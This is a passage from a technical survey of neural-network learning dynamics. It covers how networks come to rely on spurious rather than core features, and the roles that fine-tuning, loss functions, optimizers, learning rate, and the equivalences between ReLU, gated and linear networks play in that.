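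The outcome also depends on the model. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity. Full fine-tuning did worse in 28 of 109 conditions. EEGPT lost 5.1 points on average, while CBraMod gained 5.9. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion but did not try LP-FT, which would have tested that explanation.

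Related damage can occur in language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored 2 to 3% worse on several benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They did not find this effect in a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

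Their explanation relies on the fact that linear networks learn modes in stages. Suppose a pretraining task and a fine-tuning task share their modes but give them different strengths. Fine-tuning changes the modes the network has already learned and leaves the others at zero. If a mode has strength 1 in pretraining and 3 in fine-tuning, a network that never learned it has a pretraining error of 1 from that mode, while a network that learned it and was then fine-tuned has an error of (3 − 1)² = 4. With longer pretraining, the network learns more modes that fine-tuning can distort. This mechanism doesn't require a random head, and it hurts performance on the original task in directions that the fine-tuning data do cover.

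Language models are often fine-tuned without a random head. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) point out that studies reporting strong generalisation after fine-tuning reuse the pretrained output layer, so those results are not directly comparable with those of Kumar and colleagues. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues also kept this layer in their own models, which had up to 32 billion parameters. These models often generalised well, but each failed on at least one test set. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 86.0% on a dataset similar to its training data but 49.7%, about chance, on a dataset of sentence pairs with similar wording.

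Good linear features seem to remain useful when all the weights of a language model change. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, replaced the answers to familiar questions with arbitrary labels. For example, they gave every place in Europe the same animal name as its label. They fine-tuned eleven models on some of the places and tested them on the rest. Across 70 such relations, accuracy on the unseen cases correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with how well a linear classifier could predict the original answers from the model's features before fine-tuning. The correlation remained at 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for factors such as how well the model could recall the original answers. The experiment did not compare full fine-tuning with linear probing, so it cannot show how much of this knowledge was lost because fine-tuning distorted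 the features.

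## Does the order of learning decide the final predictor?

In a linear network with squared loss and plentiful data, the order of learning does not affect the final predictor. Gradient flow reaches the minimum of the training loss from almost any starting weights, so early reliance on the spurious feature lasts only if the best fit to the training data also relies on it. The order can matter when training stops early, when several predictors tie for the lowest loss, or when the loss makes the last part of training extremely slow.

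### Early and late training in the running example

When a fully connected linear network starts with weights near zero, its core and spurious coefficients first grow in the ratio of the two input-output correlations. They then turn towards the training optimum. The table compares the two stages.

| | Noisy-core, after early phase | Noisy-core, end | Clean-core, after early phase | Clean-core, end |
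|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core coefficient | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| Spurious coefficient | 0.61 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| Training error | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.126 | 0.080 |
| Test error | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.16 |

The two networks are similar after the early phase, but further training moves them in opposite directions. In the noisy-core case, the ratio of the spurious coefficient to the core coefficient rises from 1.4 to 4, and the test error rises by almost half. In the clean-core case, the ratio falls from 1.1 to 0.25, and the test error falls by more than two-thirds. The training error falls in both cases, so an engineer could not use validation data from the training distribution to decide when to stop.

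The turn is much slower than the early growth. With τ = 1, the coefficients at first grow by a factor of e about every 0.3 units of time, but near the optimum the remaining distance takes about 5 units to shrink by the same factor. A network trained for a short, fixed time may therefore still favor the feature it favored at the start.

For each type of data, the network reaches the same final predictor from different starting weights. If an engineer first trains a noisy-core network on data without the spurious correlation, it might start with a coefficient of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious feature. It still drifts to 0.2 and 0.8, so learning the core feature first gives no lasting protection. A clean-core network that starts by copying the spurious input ends at 0.8 and 0.2.

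### Scarce data

If there are fewer training examples than input dimensions, many linear predictors fit the labels perfectly. A fully connected linear network that starts near zero ends at the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, because its coefficients change only within the span of the training examples.

If the only training example has label 1, core input 1 and spurious input 3, the smallest coefficients that fit it are 0.1 on the core input and 0.3 on the spurious input, so the spurious input supplies 0.9 of the output. The spurious input's larger scale makes the network learn it faster and also lets it produce the output with a smaller coefficient. Fast learning does not cause the heavy final use here, because solving directly for the smallest coefficients, without any training, gives the same answer.

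### Why an early preference lasts under logistic loss

Two classes are linearly separable if some linear classifier classifies every training example correctly. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. It falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so on separable data the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. Puli and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Soudry and colleagues that the limit is the direction of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1.

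For a linear classifier, this limit does not depend on which feature training favoured early on, but the classifier may take an impractically long time to reach it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) demonstrated this with a dataset of four distinct points. The core input equals the label, which is 1 or −1. The spurious input is also 1 or −1 and matches the label with probability p. The max-margin classifier ignores the spurious input for any p below 1, but after long training the learned classifier still used it, and used it more when p was higher.

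The exponential loss, e^(−m), behaves like the logistic loss for large margins and gives a simple exact solution for a one-layer classifier. Let m₊ be the margin on examples whose spurious input agrees with the label, and m₋ the margin on the others. These margins are the sum and the difference of the core coefficient v₁ and the spurious coefficient v₂. Gradient flow gives

dm₊/dt = 2p e^(−m₊)

dm₋/dt = 2(1 − p) e^(−m₋)

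Starting from zero, the solutions are

m₊ = ln(1 + 2pt)

m₋ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The spurious coefficient is half the difference between these margins. It rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never falls. The spurious input loses influence only because the core coefficient keeps growing slowly, like ln t. The table shows the ratio v₂/v₁ for p = 0.95, the level of correlation in Waterbirds, alongside the ratio for the same classifier under squared loss.

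| Time | Squared loss | Exponential loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

For both classifiers, the ratio starts at 0.9 and approaches zero. Under squared loss, the early preference is gone by time 100. Under exponential loss, it is still visible at time one million because examples with large margins produce almost no gradient to correct it. The classifier trained with exponential loss still labels all four points correctly, but at time 100 a spurious input three times as large as in training could reverse its prediction.

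Nagarajan and colleagues call this effect statistical skew. They prove that the ratio shrinks like 1/ln t in a broader class of tasks, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger. In these tasks, a core feature determines the label, and a two-valued spurious feature is independent of the core feature within each class. The proof also assumes that the max-margin classifier for the data ignores the spurious feature.

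One test for statistical skew in neural networks used two copies of every training image, one with a spurious feature that matched the label and one with a spurious feature that conflicted with it. The matching images were then duplicated until they outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Duplication adds no new points, so it leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged. But a fully connected network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 both relied more on the spurious feature when trained on the duplicated data. In these experiments, the proportion of each kind of image in the training data affected the final predictor.

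### When the max-margin classifier uses the spurious feature

On realistic data, a classifier may rely on the spurious feature even after unlimited training. Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more MNIST or CIFAR-10 images by core features alone takes larger weights, and suggest that this is because larger samples contain more difficult images. Separating only the few images that contradict the spurious feature therefore takes smaller weights than separating the whole dataset. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the spurious feature for the majority and the core features for this minority.

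They call this geometric skew. Let r be the size of the core weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the spurious input is 1 or −1, its coefficient in the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ v₂ ≤ 1/r − 1

If r is 0.04, the spurious coefficient is at least 0.6. Flipping the spurious input then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify an example whose margin was 1. If r is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier does not use the spurious input. A ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 images with an added line whose colour predicted the class only in training. The line reduced accuracy after the shift by at least 10 percentage points.

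Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, studied models of increasing size, including some large enough to fit every training example. They reweighted the loss so that each group, meaning each combination of label and spurious feature, counted equally. On CelebA, the narrowest ResNet-10 had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, but networks wide enough to reach zero training error had worst-group errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, they trained logistic regression on random features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, but among models that fitted every training example the lowest was 42.4%. Average test error fell as models grew on both datasets.

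In their linear model, memorisation causes this. The model has one core input, one spurious input and N noise inputs that contain no information about the label. When N is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular. The classifier can then correct its prediction on one training example by adding weight along that example's noise vector. Each correction makes the weights larger but has almost no effect on the predictions for other examples.

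A classifier that relies on the spurious input has to memorise only the minority examples, while one that relies on a noisy core input has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples. The max-margin classifier minimises the size of its weights, so it relies on the spurious input when the minority is small enough. Sagawa and colleagues proved that its worst-group error is at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing, if at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples belong to the majority, the core input is noisy, the spurious input has little noise and N is large enough. Without noise inputs, a reweighted classifier can have a worst-group error below one-quarter with the same majority share.

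The theory also explains why reweighting fails in large models. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, giving some examples more weight does not change the max-margin classifier. Removing majority examples changes it, because a core-based classifier then has fewer examples to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the CelebA training images, balanced across the four groups, and a large network trained on them reached a worst-group error of 15.1%.

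Later work found similar problems in other settings. In 2023, Puli and colleagues showed that a classifier can rely on the spurious feature even when the core input is noise-free and there are fewer inputs than training examples. In 2025, Bombari and Mondelli showed that a very wide random hidden layer can shift weight to the spurious feature in regression without any reweighting.

### The same early preference with two different end points

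In the main experiment by Puli and colleagues, the core input equals the label and the shortcut input is 10 or −10. The shortcut has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples and 10% of test examples. Each example also has 298 noise inputs, and there are 1,000 training examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear classifier trained with logistic loss was 100% accurate on the training examples but less than 40% accurate on the test examples.

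The shortcut's average product with the label is 8, and the core input's is 1, so gradient descent puts more weight on the shortcut at first under either logistic or squared loss. But squared loss has only one minimum on these data, which puts all the weight on the core input. The data and the shortcut's early lead are the same under both losses, so the loss causes the difference in where training ends.

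The logistic classifier fits the data by using the shortcut for about 900 examples and noise for the 100 or so exceptions. Its weights on the noise inputs can be the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label. These weights raise every exception's margin by an amount proportional to the number of noise inputs, while other examples' margins change randomly by an amount proportional to the square root of that number. The weights don't help classify new exceptions, because their noise is different. On test data, the classifier was about 90% accurate when the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% accurate when it did not.

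Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut contributes more than the core input to the max-margin classifier's output when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data and the shortcut's scale and the number of noise inputs are both large enough. They also argue that a preference for simple features describes early training but doesn't by itself explain why the network fails to learn a more predictive feature later.

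### Gradient starvation and margin control

The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* also concerns the end of training, for networks in lazy training with cross-entropy loss and a small ridge penalty. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the network's final response to the second. *Gradient Starvation* proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the training examples.

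In lazy training the penalised loss has a single minimum, so the final response doesn't depend on which feature the network learns first, although the paper's informal account is about that order. The theorem therefore supports a claim about competition between features in the final predictor, but it doesn't establish that early learning causes that competition.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the ridge penalty with a penalty on squared outputs, which removes the terms that couple the features in the equations. Lim and colleagues later analysed this method as SD. On Colored-MNIST, it raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, where label noise limits any digit-based classifier to 75%. On CelebA, a variant with separate settings for each class raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%.

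The Colored-MNIST model still learned the colour. When the images contained only colour, it scored 9.4%, the same as a model trained the ordinary way, but it was much less confident in those answers, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present. Its training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%, which is far from the best fit to the training data. The researchers also chose its settings using the test environment, which would not be possible in practice.

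Puli and colleagues instead attribute the success of spectral decoupling to its tendency to equalise margins. They show that it also works in a linear task where a key assumption of the starvation theory fails, and they propose three other losses that tend to equalise margins. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over two runs, when they chose settings using validation data with and without group labels.

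| | Ordinary training | Just Train Twice | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with group labels | 70.8% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| CelebA, with group labels | 72.8% | 75.2% | 81.4% |
| CivilComments, with group labels | 60.1% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Waterbirds, without | 69.1% | 71.7% | 78.7% |
| CelebA, without | 57.5% | 53.3% | 70.3% |
| CivilComments, without | 60.7% | 53.4% | 67.8% |

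All four margin-control losses beat ordinary training on every dataset in both settings. Just Train Twice, which uses early mistakes to identify the minority, did worse than ordinary training on two datasets without group labels. The later analysis by Lim and colleagues suggests that margin-control losses help less when the core feature is noisy.

### Changing the order with a different optimizer

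Training the same network on the same data with a different optimizer tests more directly whether order matters. Dragutinović and colleagues compared gradient descent with Muon. Their theory uses a simplified Muon without momentum. If the gradient of a weight matrix has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, this version replaces it with UVᵀ, so every mode in the gradient gets a step of the same size.

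For whitened inputs and a very small aligned start, each layer's weight on a mode grows at a constant rate until the mode is complete. The mode's strength is therefore

u(t) = t² until it reaches s, and s afterwards

Under simplified Muon, a mode of strength s takes time √s to finish, while under gradient flow the time is proportional to 1/s. Modes of strengths 2 and 1 finish at times 1.41 and 1.00 under simplified Muon, so the weaker finishes first. Until then the two modes have equal learned strength, and the network does not pause at a saddle with only the stronger mode learned. Gradient flow completes the modes in the opposite order, but both methods end at the same matrix C. With finite steps, simplified Muon can oscillate around this solution because its steps do not shrink with the gradient.

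In the running example, simplified Muon doesn't even change the early ratio of the coefficients. The label is a single number, so the gradient of each weight matrix has only one nonzero singular value. Simplified Muon sets that value to 1, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. The coefficients still start in the ratio 1 to 1.4 or 1 to 1.1 and end at the training optimum.

The nonlinear digit-and-pixel experiment had a different outcome. Both features predicted the label perfectly in training, so the data did not determine which one the network should use. Dragutinović and colleagues tested the networks on images whose bright pixel belonged to a different digit. By the end of training, the network trained with stochastic gradient descent classified these images by the handwritten digit more often than by the pixel, while the one trained with Muon used the pixel more often.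 The first network's greater reliance on the digit remained stable over 100 passes through the data.

Linear classifiers fitted to the last hidden layer recovered both features throughout training with every optimizer. The choice of optimizer therefore affected how much the output relied on each feature, but not whether the network had learned it. This resembles the third explanation.

Gradient descent did better on digits alone, but this advantage reversed as the pixel got brighter. The same advantage and reversal appeared on mismatched images when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. These results don't isolate the effect of order, because optimizers can also differ in which final solution they favour among those that fit the data equally well.

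### A linear task in which the optimizer changes the answer

The routing task shows such a dependence in a network without nonlinear activations. The task has seven input sources and seven output destinations. Each source encodes the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network must map each number to the same output vector regardless of the source. Each source has its own linear encoder, each destination has its own linear decoder, and all share a hidden layer.

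Dragutinović and colleagues trained on 14 of the 49 combinations of source and destination. Stochastic gradient descent learned a mapping that also worked for the other 35. Simplified Muon fitted the 14 training combinations equally well but failed on the rest. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 after gradient descent, matching the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank after simplified Muon.

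The explanation again involves speed. Under gradient descent, a representation shared by all combinations grows faster than separate representations for each one, because it receives gradient from all of them. Equalising the steps removes that advantage. Both solutions have essentially zero training loss, so the one that grows first can become permanent. This cannot happen in the running example, because only one predictor has the lowest loss.

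The researchers found a similar difference in a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. They trained it to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with gradient descent also learned to count in steps of −2, which were absent from training, but the model trained with Muon did not. Neither model generalised to the missing step when the researchers switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalisation or added the fully connected layers that transformers normally contain.

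### Learning rate and batch size

For a linear network with squared loss and a unique training optimum, any learning rate small enough for training to converge gives the same final predictor. The learning rate can matter in classifiers that fit their training data perfectly. On CelebA, Puli and colleagues found that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points across combinations of learning rate and weight decay. The best model was trained with a larger learning rate and had similar losses on examples that agreed with the shortcut and examples that disagreed with it. Puli and colleagues suggest that unstable training stops the margins from growing and so acts like margin control.

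Barsbey and colleagues reported in 2025 that large learning rates improve robustness to spurious correlations across many datasets, architectures and optimizers. Their tests included Waterbirds, CelebA and a dataset they made from pairs of MNIST digits, with a bright digit as the spurious feature and a dimmer one as the core feature. With larger learning rates, the networks responded more to the core digit. They link the benefit to confident mistakes on examples that contradict the spurious feature. Such mistakes produce especially large gradients under cross-entropy. Their study focuses on tasks where the core feature determines the label, so it doesn't show that a large learning rate would help in the noisy-core case.

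Batch size may have a similar effect. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models each training example as a player that can push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. An example's payoff is higher when its gradient aligns with the batch's average gradient, so the payoff for choosing a feature rises as more examples choose it. Random variation between batches occasionally makes players switch features. The paper proves that full-batch gradient descent settles mainly on the shortcut, while mini-batch training settles mainly on the core feature.

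The proof assumes that the network has already formed two separate subnetworks, one for each feature. A fully connected linear network with small initial weights violates this assumption because its hidden units all compute nearly the same mixture of the features. The experimental support is that smaller batches reduce colour bias on Colored-MNIST, which agrees with the predicted direction but does not test the game model itself.

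Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, give another reason why noisy training might change the end point. They study which minima stochastic gradient descent can stay near. In their analysis, a minimum is more stable when the loss curves in similar directions for many examples, as happens when the network uses a shared feature for those examples. A network that memorises each example with a separate hidden unit lacks this overlap and is less stable. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks regions where the loss is flat, strengthens the bias towards shared features.

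This instability could discourage the solutions that Sagawa and colleagues describe, in which a network uses the shortcut and memorises the exceptions. It could also favour a shortcut that nearly all examples share. The theory does not show which effect is larger, because Chang and Khanna analyse a task with no spurious feature, in which the label is the product of two inputs.

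## Where nonlinear networks behave like linear ones

On some data, a two-layer ReLU network learns the same sequence of functions as a linear network, at half the speed. The linear results about core and spurious features then apply to it unchanged. Other results show a weaker correspondence between nonlinear and linear networks. Some match a ReLU network to a combination of several linear networks, while others cover only the start of training or are based on similar loss curves.

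### Exact equivalence on symmetric data

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, proved this equivalence for ReLU networks without bias terms. The data must satisfy two symmetry conditions:

- The inputs x and −x are equally common.
- Reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the label, so y(−x) = −y(x).

The ReLU function is half its input plus half the input's absolute value:

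ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|

A two-layer ReLU network computes ½W₂W₁x plus a function that has the same value at x and −x. On symmetric data, this function can only add error, because any correction at x shifts the output in the wrong direction at −x. The best fit is therefore linear, and under squared loss it is the training optimum of a linear network.

The path to the optimum is also the same. With small starting weights, the hidden units soon line up along a single direction v. Units with positive output weights respond when v·x is positive, and units with negative output weights respond when it is negative. The simplest such network has two units and computes

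ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x) = v·x

Each unit trains on only half of the inputs. But every example (x, y) in one half has a partner (−x, −y) in the other, and the two have the same products xxᵀ and yx. Each half of the data therefore has the same input covariance and input-output correlation as the whole. The only difference is that each unit receives gradient from half as many examples, so

ReLU network at time t = linear network at time t/2

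The ReLU network's weights are √2 times as large as the linear network's, which compensates for the units that are inactive on any input. The result holds for both squared and logistic loss. With whitened inputs, it gives a closed-form learning curve for a ReLU network trained in the rich regime.

The proof assumes that the units initially lie along one line and that the positive and negative output weights have equal total size. Small random weights meet these assumptions only approximately. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues that started from such weights, the ReLU network's rescaled weights differed from the linear network's by less than 0.3%.

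The running example satisfies the symmetry conditions if its noise is Gaussian and the data are unlimited. Its label is not an exact function of the inputs, but under squared loss only the average label for each input affects gradient flow, and that average is linear in the inputs. In the noisy-core case, a bias-free ReLU network with very small starting weights therefore shifts weight towards the spurious input late in training, as a linear network does.

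When every hidden unit in a ReLU network computes a multiple of ReLU(v·x) or ReLU(−v·x), last-layer retraining helps the network no more than it helps a linear one. The best new last layer only rescales the output, so the test error after retraining is the same as for a linear network with one hidden unit. Adding ReLU activations does not, by itself, make a network separate the core feature from the spurious one.

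### What breaks the equivalence

Photographs do not satisfy the symmetry conditions. The Waterbirds dataset would satisfy them only if it also contained the negative of every waterbird picture, labeled "landbird".

Zhang and colleagues tested a slight violation of symmetry by moving one of six points in a plane by a distance δ. The ReLU network first followed the linear network to a nearly linear solution and stayed there for a time roughly proportional to 1/δ, then reached a nonlinear solution. An almost symmetric dataset can therefore delay nonlinear learning for a long time, but it does not prevent it the way exact symmetry does.

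This matters in practice for data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples. An earlier theoretical study by Lyu and colleagues added the example (−x, −y) for every (x, y). If a task has no linear solution, adding these examples can make a two-layer bias-free network fail where it might otherwise have learned the task.

Noise in the labels also breaks the symmetry of a finite dataset, because the noise at x need not be the negative of the noise at −x. Zhang and colleagues cite a result by Boursier and Flammarion that the ReLU network still converges to the least-squares solution when the inputs are evenly distributed, the target is linear with noise, and the number of training examples is above a certain threshold.

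Greater depth can also break the equivalence. A two-layer bias-free network cannot represent any nonlinear function that satisfies y(−x) = −y(x), but a three-layer one can, and such networks learn nonlinear solutions on symmetric data when the target is nonlinear. In simulations with a linear target, the weights of deep ReLU networks resemble those of deep linear networks. Zhang and colleagues proved that if the weights ever take a particular form, they keep it and the network trains like a deep linear one. It is only conjectured that training brings the weights to this form.

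### Bias terms

A bias also violates the conditions, because it acts like an extra input that always equals 1 and never −1. *Bias-driven Alignment of Linear and ReLU Networks* (2025) reports experiments in which adding biases nevertheless made ReLU networks more linear. In rich training, ReLU networks with biases learned in much the same way as linear models. On nonlinear problems, the resemblance lasted only for an early phase, when both the learning curves and the hidden representations looked linear. Biases also produced early linearity in image classification.

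The two results are compatible because the proof gives sufficient conditions for linear behaviour, not necessary ones. A two-layer network without biases gains nothing from its nonlinearity on symmetric data, but may need it on other data even for simple tasks. For example, if all the labels equal 1, a single bias in the last layer fits them perfectly, but a bias-free network has to approximate the constant by combining many ReLU units.

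A bias can also make a single unit behave linearly. The unit ReLU(w·x + b) equals w·x + b whenever w·x + b is positive, so a large enough positive bias makes the unit linear on all the data. Either effect could contribute to the observed alignment, but neither proves that ordinary training produces that alignment.

In the experiments, biases also strengthened the preference for simple solutions and led networks to over-represent features associated with simple tasks. This would favour whichever feature is simpler, core or spurious. If the spurious feature is colour and the core feature is shape, for example, it would favour the spurious feature, because colour is simpler than shape.

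### Gated linear networks and the neural race

Some ReLU networks behave like several linear networks at once. Zhang and colleagues showed this for networks whose training inputs are all perpendicular to one another. The hidden units divide into two groups. One group trains like a linear network on the examples with positive labels, and the other trains like a linear network on the examples with negative labels.

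*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) develops a general model called the gated linear network. It consists of linear layers connected by paths, with gates that open or close parts of the network for each input. A ReLU unit has a similar gate, which is open when its weighted input w·x is positive. But this gate depends on weights that change during training, whereas in the gated linear network the researchers specify the gates in advance, as part of the data.

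This makes the network solvable even though it computes a nonlinear function. Let g be 1 when a path is open for an example and 0 when it is closed. The path then has its own input-output correlation,

C for the path = average of g y xᵀ

and each pair of paths has its own input covariance, which averages xxᵀ over the examples for which both paths are open. Gradient flow depends on no other property of the data, so each path trains like a linear network on its own subset of the examples. If the matrices for all the paths share the same directions and the weights start aligned with them, the modes separate as before. The late-fusion network from the first explanation is a special case in which every gate is always open.

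Saxe and colleagues describe training as a race between paths. A layer's weights grow faster when inputs and labels are more strongly correlated and when more paths use the layer. They demonstrated the effect of sharing a layer with a version of the routing task that Dragutinović and colleagues later used to compare optimizers. They trained each of the seven sources with four of the seven destinations. The shared middle layer was active in all 28 trained combinations, but each source's own layer was active in only four. The middle layer therefore learned faster, and its singular values changed √7 times as much. The trained network was correct on the 21 combinations left out of training.

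The race favours features that are strong and widely shared in the training data, whether or not they remain predictive after a distribution shift. In Waterbirds, sharing alone gives the core feature a small advantage, because the bird indicates the right label in every image and the background in only 95% of them. A background with a strong enough signal would still win. The reduction therefore extends the first explanation to some nonlinear tasks, but it does not imply that spurious features generally win.

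### Matching a ReLU network to a gated one

Saxe and colleagues compared their gated network with ordinary ReLU networks on the exclusive-or task. The gated network had four paths, each open for one of the four possible inputs. Its exact solution closely matched the loss curves of ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and small starting weights. They chose the gates by hand, so the match did not show which gates a ReLU network would develop by itself.

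In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) call a gated linear network a rectified linear network if it gives the same output as a particular ReLU network on every training example throughout training. Every ReLU network has a matching rectified linear network, because one can record which units are active at each moment and use that record as the gates. But this requires training the ReLU network first, so it can't be used to predict how that network will learn. The correspondence becomes useful when a few fixed gates, chosen before training, are enough to match the ReLU network's outputs.

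The simplest example from Jarvis and colleagues adds a third input to the exclusive-or task. The first two inputs and the label are each 1 or −1, and the exclusive-or of those inputs determines the label. The third input equals Δ times the label, so it predicts the label by itself. Jarvis and colleagues solved two gated networks for this task, one with a path for each of the four examples and one with a path for each of the two classes. In simulations, the ReLU network's loss curve followed that of whichever gated network learned faster.

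A path for one example has strength ¼√(2 + Δ²). A path for one class has strength Δ/2, because the first two inputs cancel when averaged over the class, leaving only the third. The two strengths are equal at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82, and above this value the class path leads. This is the crossover that Jarvis and colleagues report.

The same solution shows what would happen if the third input were spurious, although they did not treat it that way. Suppose the third input's sign reverses after training. If each hidden unit points towards one training example, the ReLU network's output is (2 − 3Δ²)/(2 + Δ²) times the true label. If the units respond only to the third input, the output is −1 times the true label.

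| Δ | Strength, one path per example | Strength, one path per class | Output after the reversal, divided by the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1.00 | −1 |

Below the crossover, the network still classifies correctly after the reversal, but above it the network gets every example wrong. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, so once the faster one has removed the error, no gradient remains to build the other. The relative speed of learning along nonlinear paths can therefore permanently affect the final predictor, unlike the order of learning in a linear network with a single training optimum.

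Jarvis and colleagues also studied a task in which a network lists the properties of an object, some of which depend on context, such as the setting where the object appears. With three contexts, the ReLU network behaved like a gated network in which each context-dependent path was open in two contexts. These paths produced some wrong properties, which other paths cancelled. The network shared units between contexts instead of developing a separate module for each one, because sharing reduced the loss faster. More contexts and more hidden layers strengthened this tendency.

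This matters for the third explanation because last-layer retraining works best when the hidden layer keeps features apart. The results for contexts suggest that ReLU networks don't automatically separate features, because a solution they learn faster may mix them.

### Learning in stages across architectures

Many nonlinear networks show the same plateaus and sudden drops in loss that the exact solutions predict for linear networks. In their work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, Zhang and colleagues give a single explanation that covers fully connected networks, convolutional networks and networks with attention, the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. In this explanation, a "unit" is a hidden neuron in a fully connected network, a filter in a convolutional network and an attention head in a network with attention.

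They proved that any point where a narrow network has zero gradient corresponds to points in a wider network that compute the same function and also have zero gradient. For example, adding a ReLU unit whose input and output weights are all zero changes neither the function nor the gradients of the existing weights. They also proved that certain relations between units persist under gradient flow. For example, two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional, so together they can compute only what a single unit could.

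These facts provide a possible route for learning in stages, in which the network passes near a solution that needs one unit, then near one that needs two, and so on. Each stage raises the rank of the learned matrix in a linear network and adds kinks to the learned function in a ReLU network. These facts do not show that training follows this route. Zhang and colleagues analysed that question only for two-layer networks of particular kinds, partly with heuristic arguments, and found two mechanisms.

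In linear networks, stages come from differences between the modes. Suppose the strongest mode has strength s₁, the next has strength s₂ and the weights start at size ε. When the weights for the strongest mode reach ordinary size, those for the others are still of order

ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

For strengths of 2 and 1 and a starting size of one millionth, this is about one thousandth.

In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's input weights, stages of learning can come from differences in the starting weights instead. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, is one such network. A small initial lead grows into a large one, as the simple model dv/dt = v² shows. Its solution is 1/(1/v₀ − t) for a starting value v₀. If one unit starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0008, the first reaches 1 at time 999, when the second is still at 0.004.

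Simulations confirmed that the mechanisms behind the plateaus respond differently to changes in the data and the network. Making all the modes equally strong removed the later plateaus in linear networks but only shortened them in linear self-attention. Adding units barely affected linear networks but shortened the plateaus in self-attention, because the largest values in a larger sample of starting weights are closer together. A plateau in a nonlinear network therefore does not establish that its data contain one strong feature and one weak one.

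### Leaving the first saddle

The most precise results for deep nonlinear networks concern the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analysed fully connected networks with one output, squared loss and smooth activations that pass through zero with a positive slope, such as tanh. They assumed that the first r layers start with weights of small size ε and the remaining layers with weights of ordinary size. If Γ is the length of the input-output correlation C, the time needed to leave the saddle near zero is proportional to

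- 1/Γ for r = 1
- ln(1/ε)/Γ for r = 2
- 1/(Γε^(r − 2)) for r = 3 or more

Linear networks have these same delays when all r of their layers start small. The nonlinear law has the same form, with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. For instance, with four small layers, halving ε makes the delay about four times as long, whether the network has four layers or ten.

The linear calculation relies on a conserved quantity, the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers. In a smooth nonlinear network with activation σ, this difference changes at a rate that depends on zσ′(z) − σ(z), where z is the input to a unit. For tanh, this expression is about −⅔z³ when z is small, or −0.0007 at z = 0.1. Rawal and DeWeese proved that the resulting errors stay small until the network has left the saddle. They ran simulations with one to six small layers and fitted one constant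 for each number of layers. The law then closely predicted the escape times at other values of ε.

The law also describes what the network learns first. As a network with one output leaves the saddle, it grows along the single direction C, which fixes the relative weights of the target's features. It therefore does not learn them one by one, even if the target contains several nonlinear features. In the running example, the coefficients on the core and spurious inputs would start to grow together, as they do in a linear network. A feature with no linear correlation with the label, such as an exclusive-or of two balanced inputs, contributes nothing to C and so does not affect this first step.

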